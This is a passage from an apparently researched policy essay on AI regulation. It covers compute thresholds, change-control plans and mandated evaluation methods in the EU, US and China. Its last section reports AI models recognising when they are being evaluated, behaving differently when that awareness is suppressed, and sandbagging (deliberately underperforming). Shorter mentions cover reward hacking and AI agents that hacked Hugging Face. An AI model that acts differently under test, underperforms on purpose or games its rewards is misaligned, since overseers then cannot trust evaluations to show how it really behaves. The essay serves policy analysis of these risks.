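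The FDA, for example, authorised Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, through De Novo with a plan attached, and its makers later updated it without a new submission. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions for the update. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease it clears). No patient could appear in both the training data and the test data. The makers also had to show that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

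Few manufacturers used the plans at first. Almarie and colleagues found them in 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) and suggest that manufacturers were unsure how to use them. But the final guidance came out on 4 December 2024, after nearly all of that year's applications had been submitted, so the figure mostly reflects what firms did under a new law and draft guidance. Uptake may have risen since then.

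A change control plan lets a manufacturer update a device's software without a new submission, but the manufacturer has to decide in advance which changes it will make and how it will judge them. A better testing method or an unforeseen improvement may still need a new submission. A mistake in a plan has smaller consequences than one in the European emissions cycle did, because each plan covers one device and its maker can ask the FDA to change it. The FDA relies on the plan to catch updates that make the device worse, whether or not a clinician has to review the software's output.

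When a device with a plan becomes a predicate, Section 515C also requires a newcomer to compare its product with the version that the FDA originally reviewed, before any changes under the plan. This keeps changes that reviewers have not examined individually out of the chain of predicates, but it also keeps the standard from rising when the predicate improves. If the first version of the brain-scan program found 88% of bleeds and updates have since raised that to 94%, a rival still only has to match the 88%.

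## Are training-compute thresholds already out of date?

Unlike device regulators, the lawmakers who set out in 2023 to regulate the most capable AI models had no catalogue of earlier products to compare new ones with, so they based their rules on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and American laws have mostly used 10²⁶. Dozens of models have since passed the EU threshold, while some of the most capable models of 2026 have stayed under 10²⁶.

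### What the number measures

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, as the model works through text in small pieces called tokens. Training the usual kind of language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Meta disclosed that its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and had processed about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

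If a developer keeps those figures secret, someone who knows the hardware can estimate the total from the number of chips and the time they ran. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip in 2023 and 2024, might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Ten thousand of them would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations.

Researchers expected this total to indicate ability because of scaling laws, which are regular relationships between training resources and model quality. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes and measured their loss, which shows how badly a model predicts the next token. When model size and data were in the best proportion, loss varied with computation to the power of −0.05, so ten times the computation cut the loss by about 11%. Each reduction was modest, but the trend held over several orders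 of magnitude, and models with lower loss also tended to do better at other tasks.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give further reasons for using computation as a proxy for capability in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Developers can estimate it before training starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Outsiders such as the company renting out the chips can potentially check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Computation also costs money, so a high threshold covers the richest developers and exempts universities and small firms. Erben and colleagues concede that the link to capability is imperfect but judge every other measure worse for this purpose.

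### Where the lines stand

The 10²⁶ figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above it. No model on the market had reached it at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before the release of xAI's Grok 3, the first model to exceed the threshold, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

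California revived the figure in its law SB 53, and New York and Illinois followed. New York's law, the RAISE Act, originally also set a floor of $100 million in computing costs and covered distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording.

| Rule or proposal | Training compute | Test of the developer's size | Status |
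|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | 10²⁶ | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Duties since August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million revenue, for the strictest rules | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | As in California | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | As in California | Enacted by August 2026 |
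| Great American AI Act | 10²⁶ | As in California | Discussion draft in the House |
| Anthropic's framework | 10²⁵ | $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion AI research spending | Basis of a draft federal bill |

The proposal in the last row has caused the most argument. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, published a framework for federal law with a compute threshold one-tenth of California's. It then drafted a bill from the framework for a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the company's head of federal affairs, who described the draft as a translation of the framework that left out some of what Anthropic wants in law.

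Anthropic's draft bill leaked in mid-October. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and by 20 October Anthropic had said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). In November, the law firm Baker Botts still described it as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals (*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

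The argument over the compute threshold resumed on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for legislation. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (The National, 2026) lists the five elements he asked for, which include outside auditors and limits on how fast AI may improve itself, but no compute threshold. Even so, Sacks attacked the 10²⁵ figure again the same day.

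### A trigger is not a design standard

These rules use computation only to trigger duties such as testing models, publishing safety plans or reporting incidents. They don't prescribe how much computation a developer uses or how it trains. The 1990 fuel law led refiners to add MTBE to gasoline, but a developer can exceed a compute threshold with any architecture and continue training.

An out-of-date training-compute threshold can cover too many models, so that developers pay for audits and reports on models that aren't dangerous, or too few, so that a dangerous model reaches the public without them. It would hold technology back only if developers changed their designs to stay below it, or if the duties it triggers were tied to an old method.

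### How far efficiency moves the line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation by improving data, architectures and training methods. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, nearly a threefold improvement each year. Their range was five to fourteen months, equivalent to an improvement of about 5.3 to 1.8 times a year.

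Suppose a model needed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 to reach some worrying ability. The table shows how much compute a developer would need to reach the same ability in later years if efficiency improved threefold or sixfold a year. The sixfold rate is a little above the top of that range.

| Year | Improving 3 times a year | Improving 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
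| 2025 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 2026 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

The 10,000 chips that took 29 days to train a model in 2023 could train an equally capable one in 2026 in 26 hours at the slower rate, or in a little over three hours at the faster one. A fixed compute threshold would miss the 2026 model by a wide margin.

These figures are rough because researchers measure efficiency on tests that models have already passed, and it's easier to reduce the compute an ability requires once somebody has shown how to achieve it. But even if efficiency improves by only 1.8 times a year, the compute required falls to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three years, well under the EU's threshold.

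Developers have also been using more computation. In 2023 the EU's threshold covered GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, counted over 30 in *Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4* (2025). In April 2026 Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens more would probably pass the threshold within months. The Center for Data Innovation cites an Epoch projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the American threshold of 10²⁶ by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030.

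### Abilities that the count misses

A regulator could account for efficiency gains by lowering the threshold by a set factor each year. The harder problem is that capability now comes from several sources, and training compute measures some of them poorly or not at all.

The clearest case is reasoning at run time. Since OpenAI released its o1 models in September 2024, developers have sold systems that work through a problem at length before answering. This computation happens each time a user asks a question, so it doesn't count towards the training total. The same model may solve much more if it spends a day on a problem instead of a minute.

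Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* compares this score to a chess rating, with a level of ability for each model and a level of difficulty for each benchmark. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. Run-time computation probably doesn't account for the whole gap, because developers also put most of their effort into reasoning models in that period.

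Reinforcement learning is the next gap. In this stage of training, the model attempts tasks such as writing code, and the process strengthens whatever led to success. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and the scaling-law paper's lead author, released figures on how much difference it makes. He was responding to a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the industry treat loss after pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, as a shared speed limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives these values for OpenAI's models, scored on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index.

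| Model | Loss after pre-training | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their ability scores differ by 22 points. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, while their ability scores rose from 130 to 140.

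Kaplan's figures measure loss, not computation, so they are only indirect evidence against a compute threshold. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computation, which a law can include in the total. California's law does this and also counts any later fine-tuning. Erben and colleagues recommend that EU regulators similarly count all computation that directly helps update the released model's parameters, unless a specific exception applies. This would still leave out the computation a model uses to answer questions.

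Distillation causes a different problem. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses its answers to train a small one with 2 × 10²⁴. The small model gains much of the large one's skill, but its own training falls far below the EU's threshold. A regulator could add the large model's computation to the small one's total, but then a modest chatbot would be classed with the very large model it learned from. New York's original bill explicitly covered distilled models. Unfortunately, legislators dropped this provision without replacing it.

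### What Anthropic disclosed

Most developers keep their compute figures secret. On 30 November, David Sacks estimated that the leading models were trained with around 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. If he is right, the proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about a hundred times lower.

Four days later Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and Kaplan's co-author on the scaling-law paper, said that outsiders generally overestimated how much compute the company used. Most of the Claude models the company had released in 2026, McCandlish said, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier, and several had taken much less. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* summarises the statement. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, adds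 that McCandlish confirmed that the figure included reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training.

This is the best available evidence that the American threshold covers too few models. California's definition of a frontier model excludes any model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, whatever it can do. In the summer of 2026, agents built by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face. McCandlish also said that a 10²⁶ threshold by itself had left that incident outside regulation.

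Nobody outside Anthropic has checked the statement, and it includes no figures for individual models. It also covers only most of the models, and a LessWrong commenter pointed out that the largest ones could still exceed 10²⁶. Anthropic has a stake in the argument because it supports a lower threshold. But McCandlish said a lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds.

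### Should the line go up or down?

France and Germany want the EU to raise its training-compute threshold, while Anthropic wants American lawmakers to set one at a tenth of California's. The requests come partly from different interests and partly from different ideas of what a threshold is for.

A threshold meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, such as giving real help to somebody building a biological weapon, should fall as training becomes more efficient. It will then cover a quickly growing number of developers, eventually including people with a few rented chips. A threshold meant to catch the most advanced models, whose abilities nobody has seen before, should rise as developers train with more computation. Older abilities then drop out of coverage even though they are as dangerous as ever and cheaper to obtain.

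The AI Act leans towards tracking the most advanced models. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with them and requires the European Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art. *Article 51*, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but better hardware makes large training runs more common, which is a reason to raise it.

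Erben and colleagues think it is becoming too difficult to track a fixed level of ability with a compute threshold, so they recommend using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Under their proposal, if 60 models had passed 10²⁵ and 15 of them had also passed 2 × 10²⁶, the Commission would raise the threshold to about 2 × 10²⁶ and repeat the exercise at regular reviews.

Such a moving threshold would keep the workload steady, but it relies on the most advanced models also using the most training compute. McCandlish's statement suggests that some don't. A threshold of 2 × 10²⁶ would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models while catching less capable ones from less efficient developers. A moving threshold would also be hard for a company to plan around, because whether its next model was covered would depend on what its competitors had trained.

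The European Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, which it adopts alone and which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. This is far quicker than the act of Congress that California had to wait for when it wanted to stop adding oxygen to gasoline.

The Commission has not used its power to update the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief member states that September on plans for an update. Experts including machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. By February 2026 the Commission had pushed back work on the criteria for designating models that pose systemic risk, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act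 implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). In April it still had not committed to a new threshold, and the legal text as of 27 July 2026, which includes that year's amendments, still gives 10²⁵.

The threshold allows exceptions. A developer whose model is above it can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below it if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. These two provisions could correct most of the errors described above, but they work case by case, and the Commission would have to find the models below the threshold without the notification that crossing it triggers. Delaying the designation criteria makes those models harder to find.

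American proposals vary in how easily the threshold could be corrected. California requires an annual review, but only the legislature can make changes. A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal set the threshold at 10²⁶ and let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would take effect only through a joint resolution of Congress, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If that bill had become law, its threshold would have been about as hard to change as the oxygen requirement.

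Anthropic's June framework recommends that an agency review the criteria at least once a year. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes the legal scholar Charlie Bullock, who found that the draft bill gives an agency almost no power to write rules. Bullock said one reason to leave that power out is that a hostile administration could use broad powers against a company it disliked. Letting regulators update a threshold quickly means accepting that they may update it badly or in bad faith.

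### Hooker's critique and a more modest use

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between computation and risk is highly uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number to work. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters that much smaller models such as Llama 3 8B soon outperformed.

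Llama 3 8B was not only smaller than Falcon but also used less training computation. A small model can use more computation than a large one if it processes more text, and Llama processed about 15 trillion tokens, compared with Falcon's 3.5 trillion. Even so, Llama used roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon 3.8 × 10²⁴, so the better model used about a fifth of the computation. However, Falcon was not especially efficient for its time, and both models were below every threshold in the table of laws. The comparison shows that computation ranks models unreliably, but it does not establish that a dangerous model would escape the thresholds.

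If governments insisted on thresholds, Hooker wanted the figure to change with the distribution of models and to be combined with other measures of risk in an index. She also asked lawmakers to specify which risks they had in mind.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a narrower use of thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). They agreed that computation is a crude proxy for risk, but argued that it should serve as a first filter to pick out models for closer review. The developer's obligations should then depend on other evidence. False alarms are tolerable if the review takes little effort. Heim also co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, which takes a similar position.

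I think Heim and Koessler have the stronger argument on false alarms. A developer that crosses the threshold by accident can show, with some effort, that its model is unremarkable. But the threshold doesn't flag models trained with less computation. In 2024 one could still argue that the most capable models would surely be among those trained with the most computation, and Heim and Koessler rely on that assumption. Anthropic's disclosure weakens it for a threshold of 10²⁶, though much less for one of 10²⁵.

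### Has anyone trained to stay under a line?

There is no public evidence that any AI developer has changed a model's design or cut a training run short to stay below a legal compute threshold. It is a reasonable concern, because Europe's emissions test led manufacturers to tune cars to the test cycle.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found an unusual number of French firms with just under 50 employees, the size at which many labour regulations start to apply. Similar avoidance by AI developers would appear as a cluster of models trained with slightly fewer than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Most developers keep their compute figures secret, so outsiders could not see such a cluster if it existed.

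Most of Anthropic's models fall below California's threshold, which could look like an attempt to avoid the rule. But many fall far below it, whereas a company dodging the rule would want to use as much computation as it could without crossing the threshold. Anthropic has also been campaigning to lower the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 is another possible case of avoidance. By the six-operations rule, training it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. But DeepSeek is a Chinese company, and American export controls limited the chips it could buy, so it had a strong reason to use less computation regardless of European law.

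Commercial pressure already pushes developers towards cheaper training, so it would be hard to tell when they were trying to avoid a threshold. Kaplan warned that a limit on pre-training loss could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase its score instead of doing the task. The same could happen with a compute threshold that counted only pre-training, which is a good reason to count all training compute, as California does.

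The stakes are also lower than they were for carmakers. A Volkswagen that failed the emissions test could not go on sale, while a model that crosses a compute threshold needs more paperwork and testing. For a company spending billions of dollars on AI, that extra work is a small burden compared with having a weaker model. A small firm near the threshold has more reason to stay below it, and a stricter law would give every firm more reason to do so.

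### Looking at the company instead

Some proposals would base rules on who built a model, which avoids the question of how to measure it. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), with spending on AI research as one possible test of which companies to cover. Many of the risks come from the company as a whole, such as poor security or reckless use of its own unreleased models. A spending test would also still cover a large developer that found a way to train models with less compute.

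In July 2025 Anthropic proposed transparency rules for companies with annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would base audits and assessments on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). California and Anthropic's newer framework both combine a company-based test with a compute threshold.

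The four invented developers below show how much the choice matters.

| Developer | Largest training run | EU presumption | California's strictest rules | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient large lab, $10 billion AI revenue | 6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | Yes |
| Start-up, $40 million revenue, $150 million research | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | No |
| Well-funded newcomer, no revenue, $2 billion AI research | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | No | Yes |
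| Small firm distilling another's model, $5 million revenue | 10²⁴ | No | No | No |

California's strictest rules don't cover the efficient large lab because of their compute threshold, or the newcomer because of their revenue test. Anthropic's framework covers both and exempts the start-up, which answers much of Sacks's complaint as long as a bill keeps both parts. His word "eventually" still has some force, because many ordinary companies may earn $500 million from AI as it spreads through the software industry, and Anthropic's inflation adjustment won't keep up with that. Training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP will also get cheaper. Anthropic raised the revenue threshold in its own proposals from $100 million to $500 million within a year, though the older proposal had no compute threshold.

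Revenue is also hard to measure at a company such as Google, where AI improves search and advertising but isn't priced separately. No test in the table covers the small firm with the distilled model. The EU could designate the model if the Commission learned of it, but a company-based rule would exempt the firm by design, on the assumption that dangerous abilities require a great deal of money.

Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that the computation needed to train a dangerous model could fall, and suggests that lawmakers might then want a threshold based on what a model can do rather than on training computation. Such a threshold would apply regardless of how a developer had reached an ability or how little it had spent. But somebody would have to test the model before knowing whether the law applied to it, and lawmakers would have to specify which tests count.

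## Could mandated evaluation methods freeze how AI models are tested?

An evaluation is a set of questions or tasks that shows what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Lawmakers can require developers to evaluate their models without saying how, require evaluations that meet the state of the art (the best methods in use at the time), or specify the test, including its format and pass mark.

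A rule that names a specific test can hold back AI testing, much as Europe's old driving cycle held back car testing. A rule that requires state-of-the-art evaluation should keep up with the field without being amended, but it can have the same effect as naming a test if regulators publish one method that they promise to accept.

### From a bare duty to a set formula

California's SB 53 comes close to simply requiring developers to test their models. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe. They also have to explain how they take account of national and international standards, but the law doesn't tell them which evaluations to run. A developer that finds a better test can adopt it and publish the change. An outside audit would change little if the auditor only checked whether the company had followed its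 own framework.

New York City went much further with software that screens job applicants. Under its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city's rules require the auditor to calculate the share of each group that the software selects, by sex and by race or ethnicity, and divide it by the share for the group selected at the highest rate. If the software selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The rules set no minimum ratio, so the employer only has to publish the result.

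New York's formula may stay useful for a long time because the software's job, selecting applicants, doesn't change. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why tests suit a system with a single task. Evaluators know what to measure and which inputs to expect, and others can repeat their work. A general-purpose model has no single task, so evaluators measure broad abilities such as reasoning, typically with multiple-choice questions, and the scores are often a poor guide to how well the model will do real work. The paper advises lawmakers to use technical proxies sparingly and to regulate uses instead. New York's formula fits that advice. An employer that replaced its screening software with a chatbot could still apply the formula, because the chatbot would still be selecting applicants.

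### Europe's moving target

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The requirements that protocols be both standardised and state of the art tend to conflict in a young field, because researchers have usually moved on to a better protocol by the time a standards body agrees on one.

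The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, commits developers who sign it to evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art" but names no benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a common way of scoring). It gives examples of acceptable methods, such as question sets and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Signatories must also do some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.

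The code's numbers concern the time and expertise that go into testing. It suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most risks, and it lists a doctorate or three years' work in the field among the signs of a qualified tester. The code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance.

One part of the code resembles the 510(k) route for medical devices. A developer can skip outside evaluation for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, apart from small gains that add no material risk. The developer must also know of no difference, such as a change in architecture, that it could expect to increase the risk materially. Any model on sale before the code came out in July 2025 can serve as a reference if the developer knows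 it well enough and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. Similarly, Congress let devices already on sale in 1976 serve as references for new ones.

The drafters avoided two weaknesses of the device system. A newer reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment, so developers can't build a chain in which each model is assessed only by comparison with the last. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the assessment it skipped. The TVT sling, by contrast, kept its clearance after Boston Scientific recalled the product that clearance was based on.

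A state-of-the-art duty works only if the regulator knows what the state of the art is. The experts who led the drafting of the code warned that nobody at the EU's AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier, and they called for a special unit. Their statement is reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the code's safety rules. They also asked the Commission to review the code regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

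The greater risk of a freeze in Europe comes from unfinished standards. Under the EU AI Act, a developer is presumed to comply if it meets a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that follows neither a standard nor an approved code has to show that its own method is adequate. Standards would therefore be optional, but a developer that invented a better test would have to justify using it, while others could follow the standard.

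The standards now being written deal mainly with high-risk systems such as hiring software. The EU has postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), partly because the standards weren't ready. The delay has kept Europe from locking in a method too early, but standards that take years to write will probably take years to revise.

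### China's question banks

China has come much closer to requiring a named test. Companies that offer generative AI to the public there must pass a security assessment, and SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, describes the standard for it. The national cybersecurity committee TC260 published the first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), in February 2024. A national standard based on it, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025 and kept the main figures.

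| What the company prepares or checks | Minimum size | Result it must reach |
|---|---|---|
| Questions likely to produce harmful content | 2,000, with at least 1,000 used in each check | At least 90% of answers free of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, with at least 300 used | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500, with at least 300 used | Refuses no more than 5% |
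| Keywords for spotting harmful content | 10,000, updated weekly | None |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the total | At least 98% acceptable |

The 31 risks range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to disclosing trade secrets. The questions the model should answer cover subjects such as Chinese history, customs and political institutions, so that a company can't pass with a model that refuses everything sensitive.

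Companies write the questions and are supposed to update their question banks at least once a month. The standard calls for 50 questions on each of 17 risks and 20 on each of the other 14, a total of 1,130, which leaves 870 for the company to allocate. The questions can therefore change over time, but the format stays the same, with a person or a program judging the model's answer to each question.

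That format suits a chatbot better than an agent, a system that carries out tasks such as running code or operating other software. An agent can do harm through a series of actions without writing anything objectionable. In 2024 TC260 told companies to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself, or help someone write malware or make biological weapons, but it set no test for these dangers and did not list them among the 31 risks.

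The numbers allow some flexibility. In the 2024 version, the pass marks were mandatory, but the sizes of the 2,000-question bank and the keyword library were recommendations that didn't affect the overall result. A company could also use a different method if it proved that the method was equally safe. The 2025 version keeps the 90% pass mark in its main text and moves the other figures in the table to an appendix of reference methods. It is formally a recommended standard, but its drafters intended it to support the official filing process, so a company that doesn't follow the appendix may have to explain why.

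The revision was quick, with the national standard coming out 14 months after the first version and taking effect 20 months after it. The new version added requirements for models that run on a user's own device and loosened at least one rule. The 2024 text called for measures such as suspending users who entered illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row or five times in a day, but the 2025 text lets companies set and announce the number themselves. The first version cited the 2022 edition of a terminology standard, while the new one cites that standard without a date, so any new edition applies automatically.

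The keyword library is the clearest example of a requirement that could freeze testing methods. Keyword matching is a crude way to judge text, because a harmful answer may contain no listed word and a harmless one may contain several. But the standard also provides for classification models (AI systems that sort content into categories), so companies can use the better tool while still maintaining the older one. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, said it was unclear how enforceable the stricter measures were, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how fast they update their models.

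### How long a test lasts

Tests of the most advanced abilities have been wearing out faster than China or Europe plans to revise its rules.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish the best models. Between those two results the problems had changed. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a corrected set of 43 problems, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

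SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix real software faults by running automated tests on each fix. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after people checked its 500 problems, and stopped endorsing it in February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* explains why. Models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

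METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR published revised measurements, *Time Horizon 1.1*, in January 2026. By May, it was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and the newest model on its chart had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

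| Test or rule | Published | What happened next | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Time Horizon 1.1 | January 2026 | Unreliable for the longest horizons by May 2026 | Over 3 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | Saturated in September 2026 | 14 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026 | 18 months |
| China's TC260-003 | February 2024 | National standard took effect in November 2025 | 20 months |
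| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Drafters suggested a review every two years, for example | 24 months |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because these tests measure frontier abilities, where progress is fastest. A test of whether a chatbot insults people may last much longer. The regulators in the table are also quick by historical standards. Europe took about a decade to replace its driving cycle.

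A saturated test can still be useful to a regulator. If a law requires extra security for any model that can find serious flaws in software, passing an old test of this ability is enough to show that a model has it, even if the test can't measure the full extent of its skill. Saturated or not, a flawed test is a problem when a developer uses a low score as evidence that a model is safe. If the test rejects correct solutions, as part of SWE-bench Verified did, the model looks less dangerous than it is.

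Saturation is also a problem for the European code's comparisons with reference models. If the reference scores 98% on a benchmark and a much more capable model also scores 98%, the new model appears no riskier. The code guards against this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks, but a developer that wants to skip outside evaluation has little reason to be the first to declare a benchmark out of date.

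### When the model recognises the test

Models can often detect evaluations, because test questions tend to be tidier than real requests and many published tests end up in later models' training data. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect a test, but a model can learn to do this without anybody intending it.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish evaluations from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given one example of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for human judges and 50% for guessing.

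Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, according to the system card (safety report) that Anthropic published with the model in September 2025. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this awareness, it misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, encountered the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. According to Anthropic's system card for that model, Apollo saw so much awareness of being tested that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intended) without substantial further experiments.

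The 13% includes only cases in which the model wrote down its suspicion, so the true rate may be higher. But a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. Awareness matters most in tests of how a model will choose to behave. It matters less in some tests of ability, because evaluators can retrain a model to do its best at a task and see how well it does.

Fixing a test in law would probably make it easier for models to detect that they are being tested, because a published format gives every later model the same cues. China's monthly updates to its question bank should stop models from memorising particular questions, but 2,000 short provocations still look like a test. The European code handles this better on paper. It lists a model's ability to detect evaluation as a possible source of risk, and it requires methods that reduce the chance of sandbagging (deliberately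 performing badly). It sensibly leaves the choice of methods open, since nobody yet has a dependable one.

### What fixed tests are good for

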